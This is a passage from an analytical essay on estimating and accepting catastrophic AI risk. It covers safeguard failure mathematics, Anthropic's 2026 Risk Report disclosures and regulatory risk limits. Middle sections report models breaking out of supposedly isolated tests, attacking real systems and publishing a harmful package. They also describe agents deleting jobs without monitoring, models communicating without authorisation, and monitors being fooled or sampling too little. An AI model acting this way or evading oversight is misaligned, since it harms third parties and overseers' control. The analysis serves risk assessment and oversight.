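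One opportunity came from Active Site, a nonprofit that tests what AI can do in biology. In the summer of 2025 it gave 153 novices eight weeks to learn three laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Half could use the internet, and half could use the internet and several language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks:

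| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected the models to more than double the success rate, but the models made no significant difference. The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, so the comparison is rough, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

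Experts have thus erred in both directions. AI reached its score on a written virology test years earlier than they predicted, but they greatly overestimated how much it would help novices in the lab. That overestimate casts doubt on the jump from 0.3% to 1.5%, which they based on test performance. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable, so it is weak evidence that AI doesn't help novices now.

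The same forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, so the middle half of the estimates spans a factor of 200. If the acceptance limit were 0.1%, a quarter of the forecasters would put the risk at least 20 times below the limit, and another quarter would put it at least 10 times above.

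When Parry and colleagues showed the forecasters the results and one another's forecasts, 26 of the 65 who replied lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the range became much narrower. Some of this change was probably learning, but people who see one another's answers tend to move closer together whether or not the group is right.

The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a median risk estimate of 0.18% beforehand and 0.10% afterwards. The better forecasters of the laboratory results therefore gave only slightly lower estimates. This is some reason to trust an estimate near 0.1% more than one near 10%, but it doesn't help to choose between 0.1% and 0.01%.

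### What rough estimates are good for

Supporters of measured quantities can accept all of this and still want probability estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that rough expert probabilities are the only option when a choice cannot be avoided.

Rough estimates are most useful for comparing options, because an unknown quantity often affects both options equally. In the invented event tree, five people a year seriously tried to get a model's help with a dangerous virus. If the true number could be anywhere from 0.5 to 50, the yearly chance of a pandemic without safeguards could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. But if offering the model only to approved laboratories would exclude 95% of those people, it would cut the risk to one-twentieth, however many of them there are.

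Uncertain probability estimates can show which option is safer without showing whether it is safe enough. For the laboratory release, the chance of a pandemic lies between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 20,000 a year. If the acceptance criterion is 1 in 100,000, the release meets it at the low end of the range and exceeds it fivefold at the high end. The ISO method requires this comparison with a fixed limit, so uncertainty that cancels out when options are ranked still matters when somebody has to accept the risk. It also matters when a developer chooses between releasing a model and withholding it, because weighing a possible pandemic against faster medical research requires knowing the actual size of both.

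Breaking a risk into steps also helps people see which assumption to check. The biology forecasts all depended on whether written knowledge gives a novice practical skill, which Active Site could test in an experiment. METR could criticise the phrase "Unlikely within 3 mo" because Anthropic had shared how it reached its conclusion.

But a long chain of steps also leaves more room for mistakes, as with the 30 steps in the RHIC paper. Koessler and Schuett think fault trees and event trees may be too simple on their own for catastrophic AI risks, which involve technical, economic and political events that influence one another. A tree that treats an attacker's skill and the model's helpfulness as independent will give the wrong probability if skilled attackers are better at getting the model to help.

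### Misuse and loss of control

The case for estimating is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. Misuse involves human attackers, and investigators know something about how many there have been, what they wanted and where they failed. The ransomware models could therefore start from real data. Biological attacks are far rarer, but they still follow familiar steps, and researchers can test several of those steps without handling a dangerous virus. Ord and colleagues recommend checking a risk estimate against smaller, more common disasters that the same reasoning predicts. If a model of AI-assisted attacks predicted ten small outbreaks for every large one, several years without a small outbreak would be a reason to lower the estimate.

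For loss of control, the assessor has no such list of steps to which an expert could assign probabilities. Saeri and colleagues note that experts disagreed more about risks with no historical base rate, such as misalignment. The panel's 17% for misaligned AI is therefore supported by much less evidence than an equally precise figure for cybercrime would be.

Testing is also less informative for AI. Unlike a virus, an AI system may detect that it is being evaluated and behave differently. The tests would then no longer resemble real use, which was Littlewood and Strigini's basic condition for learning anything from them. Running a million copies of a model also doesn't provide a million independent trials, because the copies have the same weights. If one would turn against its operators in some rare situation, the others probably would too.

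Developers do have a growing number of small incidents from which to estimate a rough bound, such as the OpenAI models that got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face. If there have been 100 such incidents and none became a catastrophe, the chance that the next one will is below 3% by the rule of three. At ten incidents a year, that bound still allows for a catastrophe every three or four years. The bound also assumes that the next model to get out will be no better at exploiting the opportunity than the last hundred.

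## How much safeguards reduce the risk, and what the residual figure leaves out

A developer that knew the chance of a catastrophe without safeguards would still have to work out how much its safeguards help. In the invented example, the refusal training and the separate filter each let 10% of attempts through, so together they cut the yearly chance of a pandemic from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. This residual figure assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, that both are always running, and that attackers don't look for places where they aren't.

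### Relaxing the assumptions

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause defeats several protections at once, as when a flood disables both a power station's main pump and its backup. For an AI model, the cause might be an oddly phrased request that neither the model nor the filter recognises, perhaps because the developer trained both on the same examples.

The beta-factor model, a simple tool from reliability engineering, divides each safeguard's failures into a shared part and a separate part. The shared fraction is β. If each safeguard fails 10% of the time and β is one half, then 5% of attempts defeat both safeguards through the shared cause. Each safeguard also fails another 5% of the time for reasons of its own. The chance that both fail is therefore about

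0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0525,

compared with 0.01 under independence. The residual rises from 1 in a million to about 5 in a million.

Adding a third safeguard of the same kind would hardly help. If all three share the same cause of failure, the third fails along with the others, and the residual risk stays at about 5 in a million instead of falling to 1 in 10 million, as it would if they were independent. A developer that counts its safeguards without checking for shared causes of failure can easily overstate their effect fiftyfold.

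Now suppose that the two safeguards are independent again, but that both are missing for 5% of exposure, meaning that 5% of serious attempts happen where or when neither is running. The residual is then

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.000006,

or about 6 in a million. Nearly all of it comes through the gap. Perfect safeguards on the other 95% would only bring the total down to 5 in a million, whereas closing the gap would bring it down to 1.

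The 5% figure holds only if attackers arrive at random. Someone who learns of an unprotected route will use it, so that route can carry a far larger share of attempted attacks than of ordinary traffic.

| Assumption | Chance of a pandemic per year |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100 in a million |
| Two independent safeguards, always running | 1 in a million |
| Half of each safeguard's failures shared | 5 in a million |
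| Independent, but both missing for 5% of attempts | 6 in a million |
| Shared failures and the 5% gap together | 10 in a million |
| Independent, but half of attackers find the gap | about 50 in a million |
| Every attacker finds the gap | 100 in a million |

If the acceptance limit were 2 in a million, a risk owner would accept the risk only in the second row, even though the safeguards are equally good in every row, at least when tested one at a time.

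### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic has disclosed a gap of this kind. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, covers events up to July 15. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

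In October 2024, Anthropic had planned four layers of protection against misuse: limits on who gets access, classifiers that block requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring of what the model has written, and a process for finding and fixing jailbreaks. Each layer was meant to catch what the earlier ones missed. For the contractors, a single setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging, so suspicious conversations did not reach reviewers. Outside vendors decided who got access, and Anthropic concedes that many of them could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. The layers had a common cause of failure, so β, the fraction of failures that the layers share, was close to 1.

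Because the logs were missing, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the raw transcripts of everything the contractors and staff had typed on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix it. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations containing information that could be used innocently or harmfully, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and building a weapon would take sustained help.

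That conclusion is probably right, because attackers can't seek out a gap they don't know about and very few people want to start a pandemic. Suppose the hypothetical developer has 100 million users and leaves 50,000 of them unprotected. If attackers are spread evenly among the users, the gap adds only 0.05 in a million to the yearly risk. But if one in five serious attackers got hired by a vendor, the total yearly risk would rise to about 21 in a million.

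The review is weakest on that possibility. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's transcripts would look like red-teaming. No misuse was found in a random sample of 30 of the 378 transcripts, but at 95% confidence, up to about a tenth of the 378, or some 35, could still involve it. The true number may well be zero, and staff could have checked by reading the other 348.

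A second failure affected the same platforms. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February, while the classifier gap was still open. It now says that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" at the time, and it now rates the February risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "low" rather than "very low". Anyone who accepted the residual risk in February therefore accepted more risk than the report described.

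### From "very low" to "low"

The August report also raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", for a different reason. Anthropic says its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, but that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests have made it less certain.

A developer can reasonably raise its risk estimate when it becomes less sure of the argument behind that estimate. Suppose it is 95% sure of an argument that puts the yearly risk at 1 in 100,000, and thinks the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if the argument failed. The average of the two, weighted by its confidence, is about 6 in 100,000. If an incident lowers that confidence to 80%, the average rises to about 21 in 100,000, although the developer's best guess is still 1 in 100,000.

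A reader can see from these figures that the average has more than tripled and that only the confidence has changed, but can't tell from Anthropic's wording whether the risk rose by half or tenfold, or what evidence would lower it again. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that no strict line separates "very low", "low" and "medium", so the final rating is partly a matter of feeling, and he would lean towards "medium". He also points out that Anthropic rates one component, the risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned, as "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its components, so Anthropic could hardly have rated it "very low".

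Anthropic does break the misalignment risk into parts, treating each as the product of three factors: the chance that a given kind of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The last factor corresponds to the share of attempts that get through in the pandemic example. But Anthropic describes that factor with phrases such as "likely to be mitigated". The factor is 0.3 if "likely" means that safeguards prevent 70% of the harm, but 0.01 if it means 99%, so the residual risk differs thirtyfold.

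Verbal risk ratings are also easy to mix up. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its report on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had called the alignment risk "low" although the body said "very low". Two months later, "low" became the official rating. Anthropic still released its next model, Claude Fable 5.1, whose risk it rated "low rather than very low". Under the ISO method, someone would have compared the new level with a limit set beforehand and recorded that it was still acceptable.

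### Tests that were connected to the internet

The incidents behind the higher rating were failures of containment, the measures that keep a model from affecting anything outside its test. Developers commonly switch off a model's cybersecurity safeguards to measure how well it can hack. This is reasonable if the test runs on an isolated network, because isolation replaces those safeguards, but if the network isn't isolated, the model runs without either protection.

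In September, Anthropic (2026) described four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during such tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but the outside company that supplied all four tests had mistakenly left them connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed. According to thezvi, Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

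The remaining safeguard was the model's own restraint, and its failure rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. The first three incidents involved six of the roughly 141,000 runs that Anthropic searched because a model might have reached the internet, or about 1 in 23,500. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside its stated limits, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world because the models' outputs expressed the correct belief that they were in a simulation. Even so, a safeguard with a low average failure rate can fail most of the time in the situation where the other safeguards are missing.

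Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a similar experience without any mistake in the setup. It had deliberately given models internet access and removed their usual safeguards. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), written from a security professional's point of view, reports that in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, models acted against real targets without being prompted to. Most of the actions came from Mythos 5.

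Monitoring might have limited the damage, but a monitor can make the same mistake as the model it oversees. Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another set, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had wrongly concluded that its surroundings were simulated, so it did not hold back, and the monitor accepted the same conclusion.

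Monitoring also depends on how much of the traffic is checked. According to the same commentary, Anthropic's monitors covered between 0.02% and 100% of its internal traffic, depending on the category. The cybersecurity incidents happened in a category where 0.2% was sampled. If the sampling is random, a single harmful step at that rate has a 1 in 500 chance of being checked, and a run with 1,000 harmful steps has an 86% chance of having at least one checked. Sampling is therefore fairly good at catching persistent misbehaviour but poor at catching a single irreversible act. A second stage then filters out false alarms before people review what remains, but thezvi notes that in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real problems.

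In another case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent that deleted them meant to delete only its own work, but can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

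People can see a warning and fail to act on it. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar cites OpenAI's admission that one of its teams noticed models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated it. Counting a monitor as a safeguard in a residual figure assumes that somebody will understand its alerts and respond in time.

### Risks that nobody has identified

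ISO/IEC acknowledge in a note to their definition that residual risk "can contain unidentified risk". But a team calculates residual risk for each entry in its risk register, so a risk that nobody has thought of has no entry and adds nothing to any score. In February, the risk from Anthropic's feedback platforms was unidentified in this way. ISO/IEC define a vulnerability as a weakness of an asset or of a control, so an assessment should include a filter that one setting can turn off, but it can do so only if someone knows about the setting.

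Anthropic tries to deal with unknown misalignment by listing eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as inserting hidden flaws into code or copying itself elsewhere, and argues that these are sufficient for its analysis. But thezvi objects that success against the eight listed dangers is little evidence of safety against an unlisted one, because the developer designed the safeguards with the list in view. It would be better evidence if the developer had designed them without knowing the list. Offensive hacking supports the objection. It isn't among the four threats in Anthropic's policy and has no chapter in the August report, yet incidents during hacking tests were the main reason the misalignment rating changed.

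ISO/IEC also notes that risk treatment can "create new risks or modify existing risks". Anthropic relies on reading its models' written reasoning to catch bad intentions. During training, a separate system scores a model's work, and if it scores the reasoning too, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic meant to keep the reasoning out of the scoring, but estimates that it leaked in during 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. It had previously believed that it had removed almost all such leaks. The leaks are a common cause of failure because they make every monitor that reads the reasoning somewhat less reliable.

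A search can reduce the unknown part, but it is hard to know by how much. Anthropic's first scan for containment incidents missed a set of transcripts, and the company found the fourth incident in August while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for a closer look. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four is a small number. A search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. At 95% confidence, the result rules out only miss rates above about 53%.

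### Finding faults and correcting them

A defender of the ISO method could say that this is how it should work. ISO/IEC require monitoring and review of accepted risks and define risk retention as *temporary* acceptance. Anthropic found faults, changed its ratings, and published both. It disclosed far more than it had to. Thezvi, a frequent critic, was moderately reassured because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected to hear about all of them. Other developers may have similar faults without knowing it, so judging companies by the number of faults they disclose would reward those that don't look for them.

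Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports two repairs. The company has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, and it has asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of precautions. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described a set of lesser cases, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company judged that these cases had minimal impact and informed the government agencies whose sites the models had used. Small failures like these let a developer correct its estimates before a large one happens.

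The value of a correction depends on how quickly it comes. A gap that lasts eleven months leaves its users unprotected for 92% of a year. If Anthropic had found the same gap within a week, the figure would have been 2%. Reviewers could have found it after about nine months, in the first Risk Report, but they missed it because they had not included the feedback platforms. Yearly or quarterly reviews are frequent enough for a firm whose worst case is a stolen database, but they may come too late when the worst case is a pandemic.

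Anthropic writes that finding the classifier gap implies an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That inference is right, and it applies to all of the company's safeguards. If the August report had given a residual-risk figure for each threat, it would have made sense to raise every figure a little after this discovery, including those for threats where nothing had gone wrong.

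### What would justify a reduction factor

A developer that wants to claim a hundredfold reduction needs evidence about its safeguards as they run together, everywhere people use the model. It can start with red-team results. If it tests the refusal training and the filter separately, it can learn that each stops 90% of attempts, but not whether they fail on the same ones. To find that out, it can put 1,000 varied attempts through both. About 10 should get past if the safeguards fail independently and about 52 if half of their failures are shared, a difference that a test of this size would easily detect.

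Testers also have to measure how often attackers succeed, not just how often individual requests get through. Suppose 1% of requests get past both safeguards and an attacker tries 100 different ones. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Anthropic's point about sustained help matters here, since one answer is seldom enough to build a weapon. But an attacker stuck on a single step might need only one, so the test should measure whether a persistent person can finish a whole task.

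Uptime is easier to measure and, judging by the 2026 record, more neglected. A developer can list every route to its models, including those for staff, contractors and outside testers, and test each one daily with a harmless request that the filter should block. If the model answers, the filter is off on that route. The developer can then report the share of its traffic that was covered and the length of the longest gap. Past gaps are also evidence about unidentified risk. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes, but developers are building a record of missing safeguards. A company that has found several such gaps in two years should assume that another is open now.

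Independent tests are more convincing than a company's own, provided that the testers can examine the safeguards. METR (2026) placed a researcher inside Anthropic for several weeks, and the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also read the notes made along the way would have caught the researcher almost immediately. By contrast, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on the internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only a report can criticise its argument but can't discover that a filter is off. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Under a separate agreement that Anthropic announced in September, METR is to investigate the four incidents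 with much wider access, including to transcripts and employees.

Incident data can show that a risk estimate is far too low. If a developer claims that its safeguards stop 99% of misuse attempts, and its investigators keep finding successful ones, the claim is wrong. A lack of reported incidents is weaker evidence that an estimate is high enough, because reports can include only misuse that somebody detected. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas that include hacking and biology. Logging for 50,000 contractors was off during part of that period, so some misuse may have gone undetected.

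## How low the risk must be, and who may accept what remains

Suppose the developer is right that it has cut the residual risk of a pandemic to 1 in a million a year. It still can't decide on the release until somebody says whether that is low enough. ISO/IEC 27005 leaves that choice to the organisation, but regulators of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants have had to choose specific numbers.

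### Limits in other industries

In US aviation, according to Koessler and colleagues, a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators based this limit on the accident record, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight-hours. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, so regulators set the target for all system faults together at one accident per 10 million flight-hours. They then assumed, "arbitrarily" according to the training firm Sassofia (2024), that about a hundred kinds of failure could be catastrophic, and divided the target equally among them to get the limit for each.

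The EU's aviation regulator plans to apply the same limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. Regulators can apply an existing limit to a new kind of aircraft because they already know what a crash involves and roughly how many people it can kill. No older technology is similar enough to frontier AI for its accident record to provide a limit.

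Koessler and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear regulator considers the risk of death to an individual member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, uses the same two figures for other industrial risks to the public. Above the upper figure, the activity must normally stop or change, whatever its benefits. Between the two figures, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

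Under ALARP, an operator has to adopt a further safeguard unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, covered chemical sites. It valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that costs could reach ten times the benefit before they became disproportionate. If a third safeguard cut the developer's pandemic risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million, it would save 0.9 expected lives a year, worth about £1.5 million. Using that multiple, the developer would have to install it if it cost less than about £15 million a year. ALARP requires the developer to keep looking for improvements even after it has met the upper limit, whereas under the ISO method it can stop once it has reached its acceptance criterion.

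Limits on individual risk hardly constrain a catastrophe that kills a small share of a large population. If a pandemic with a yearly chance of 1 in a million kills one million of the world's 8 billion people, the average person's risk of dying in it is 1 in 8 billion a year. Even without safeguards, that risk is 1 in 80 million, far below the level that British regulators consider broadly acceptable. For extinction, each person's risk equals the chance of the event, so a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that everyone dies would only just reach their upper limit for individual risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive recognises that society may refuse a hazard that poses little risk to any one person, so it also sets a limit on the risk of large accidents.

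### Drawing a line to a million deaths

An F-N curve shows how often accidents that kill N or more people happen. It is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths on the horizontal axis and yearly frequency on the vertical one. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph and require the whole curve to stay below it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a Dutch engineering text, gives the usual form of the line as

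frequency of N or more deaths ≤ C / N^α,

where C sets the height of the line and α its steepness. Both axes are logarithmic, so the line is straight and has a slope of −α. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. With a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times as rare.

HSE gives a single point on such a line. It proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. With a slope of −1, C is 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, and the limit for a million deaths is 0.01 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 100 million a year. With a slope of −2, C is 50² × 1/5,000 = 0.5, and the limit is 0.5 / 1,000,000², or 5 in 10 trillion a year. The line Dutch authorities use for industrial sites has a slope of −2 and is much lower, with C at 0.001.

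| Limit line | 50 or more deaths | One million or more deaths | Treated pandemic risk as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| British point, slope −1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 million | 100 |
| British point, slope −2 | 1 in 5,000 | 5 in 10 trillion | 2 million |
| Dutch line, slope −2 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 1,000 trillion | 1 billion |

The developer's pandemic risk fails all three tests, even with two independent safeguards that always run. On the five-point scales it passed before treatment.

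The choice of slope makes a 20,000-fold difference to the British limit at a million deaths. A slope of −1 treats one accident that kills 1,000 people like 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Supporters of a steeper line argue that the public minds the single disaster more, and they could add that a society has more trouble recovering from it. But it isn't obvious that a regulator should spend more to prevent a death because others would die at the same time. In its guidance for chemical sites, HSE assumed a slope of −1 and told inspectors to rely mainly on expected deaths. Its stated reason was that recent research had questioned the use of an explicit mathematical aversion to large accidents.

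Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object to limit lines of any slope because a line tests only the point where a system's curve comes closest to it. On the British line with a slope of −1, a plant that can have only one kind of accident just passes with 0.01 expected deaths a year. A plant whose curve follows the line from one death to a million also just passes, with about 0.14.

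FN-criterion lines can also give inconsistent verdicts. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, repeat an example in which the line allows accidents killing N or more people once every N years. One system kills 10 people every ten years and another kills 100 people every hundred years, so each is exactly at the limit. If a regulator assesses them together and doubles the limit to allow for two systems, accidents killing ten or more people happen 0.11 times a year against an allowance of 0.2. The pair reaches only 55% of its limit, although neither system has changed. Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, meaning average harm. That removes the inconsistency but returns to deciding by expected loss, which critics reject when the loss could be ruinous.

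Extending the British line to a million deaths is doubtful in any case. HSE based its point on the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements and a debate in Parliament. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A worldwide pandemic is much less like an accident at a chemical works than either of these is, and a million deaths is 20,000 times the number HSE considered.

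A limit set for one site in one country is also a poor guide to a risk that spreads over the whole world. For example, a Dutch proposal for national limits adds the expected number of deaths a year to three times the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the yearly toll varies. The total may not exceed 100β, where β is lower when people have less choice about the risk or benefit less from it. TU Delft gives β values of 0.1 for an imposed risk with some benefit, such as flooding, and 0.01 for one with no benefit, such as a nearby factory. For the treated pandemic risk, the expected toll is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1,000, so the total is about 3,000, far above the Dutch limit of 10 for an imposed risk with some benefit. But if a regulator scaled that limit up from 17 million Dutch people to 8 billion people worldwide, it would be about 4,700, and the pandemic risk would pass.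 If the regulator also decided that AI brings the people at risk no benefit, the limit would be about 470, and the risk would fail.

These calculations can't supply a limit for AI, because their results depend on choices the original regulators never had to make. A government would have to choose one directly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested that the chance of human extinction from AI should be no more than about 1 in 100 million a year. That limit is about 8,000 times looser than the British line with a slope of −1, which would allow 8 billion deaths once in 800 billion years. No operating record could show that a developer meets either figure. In practice, a limit this low forbids a suspect system until someone has a very convincing argument that it is safe.

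### Growth against extinction

Russell's limit doesn't depend on what AI is worth. The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), asks instead how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for growth. In the simplest version of his model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year while people use it, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society chooses how many years to use AI, then stops and keeps the gains.

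One more year of AI raises consumption by 10% and costs a 1% chance of losing everything. It is worth taking as long as a year of life is worth less than 10%/1% = 10 times a year's consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life at about six times consumption today, so society should start. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. When the ratio reaches 10, they should stop. How soon this happens depends on risk aversion, the same quantity that matters in Weitzman's theorem:

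| Risk aversion | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

So a society with a risk aversion of 1 should accept a one in three chance of extinction, and one with a risk aversion of 2 should accept only a 4% chance. Economists use both values. The result is just as sensitive to the assumed danger. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2%, the ratio is 10%/2% = 5, which is below six, so society should never start, whatever its risk aversion.

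Jones also considers an AI that cures diseases. Even very risk-averse people then accept a much larger risk of extinction, because the AI also lowers their risk of dying from disease. A reader who cares about future generations would object that extinction, unlike a death from cancer, prevents other people's descendants from being born, and that the simple model leaves those descendants out. Counting them would lower the acceptable risk, perhaps to almost nothing.

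The 1% a year that society accepts in this model is a million times Russell's limit. Jones doesn't claim that the real risk is 1%. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for setting a limit. It also assumes that one decision-maker acts for everyone and that everyone shares the gains.

### Who may accept the risk

A company's risk owner is not such a decision-maker, because a pandemic's losses fall almost entirely on people with no connection to the company and exceed anything it could pay.

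Suppose the developer is worth $1 trillion. Without safeguards, the pandemic costs the world an expected $1 billion a year (1 in 10,000 of $10 trillion). The developer can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year, even if courts hold it fully liable. A developer that considered only its own losses would therefore refuse to spend $200 million a year on safeguards that removed the whole risk, although the world would gain five times what they cost.

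Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, because an insurer has a reason to inspect safeguards and charge careless developers more. But no insurer could pay $10 trillion. American nuclear operators buy private insurance and share further costs among themselves, which together cover roughly $16 billion. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes another way to make developers pay for losses too large to compensate: courts would add punitive damages when a small accident could easily have been a catastrophe. If a developer's conduct caused $10 million of damage but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion pandemic, the court could add $1 billion. This would give the developer a reason to prevent the pandemic. But it works only if a smaller accident comes first, and the court would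 have to rely on the same uncertain probability estimates as everyone else.

A company can also give the decision to people who don't profit directly from a release. Anthropic lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the trust must approve the reviewers. The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved must not have close personal relationships with anyone there. These rules make a biased review less likely. But outside review is compulsory only once a model crosses the automated-research threshold, and Anthropic decides whether it has.

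In November 2026, METR, an outside reviewer, disagreed with Anthropic on that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR saw extensive private data, and although Anthropic could redact non-public information, METR could disclose whether any redaction mattered to its findings. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models. Anthropic still made the decision itself, but METR's disagreement was public before Anthropic announced its conclusion.

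The Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Investors who find that risk too high can decline to buy the shares, but neither they nor the rest of the public can opt out of exposure to the models.

In most dangerous industries, the operator can't accept the remaining risk alone. In Britain, a nuclear installation needs a licence to operate, and the licence requires a safety case. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from the nuclear regulator, ONR, explains how inspectors judge that case. The operator keeps prime responsibility for safety and can't delegate it, but must also satisfy the regulator. Where the hazard is high or the risk uncertain, inspectors may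 concentrate on the hazard itself. An AI regulator could similarly ask what a model could do if its safeguards failed, instead of relying on a residual-risk figure that nobody can check.

*Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, a guide for the process industries, gives the democratic reason for this arrangement. The people who benefit from a plant may not be the people it could harm, so Parliament consults both groups, decides what the public will tolerate, and empowers a regulator to enforce it. Koessler and colleagues likewise regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds for AI. But a regulator is accountable only to its own country, and if the United States licensed a model and a pandemic followed, most of the people killed would have had no vote there.

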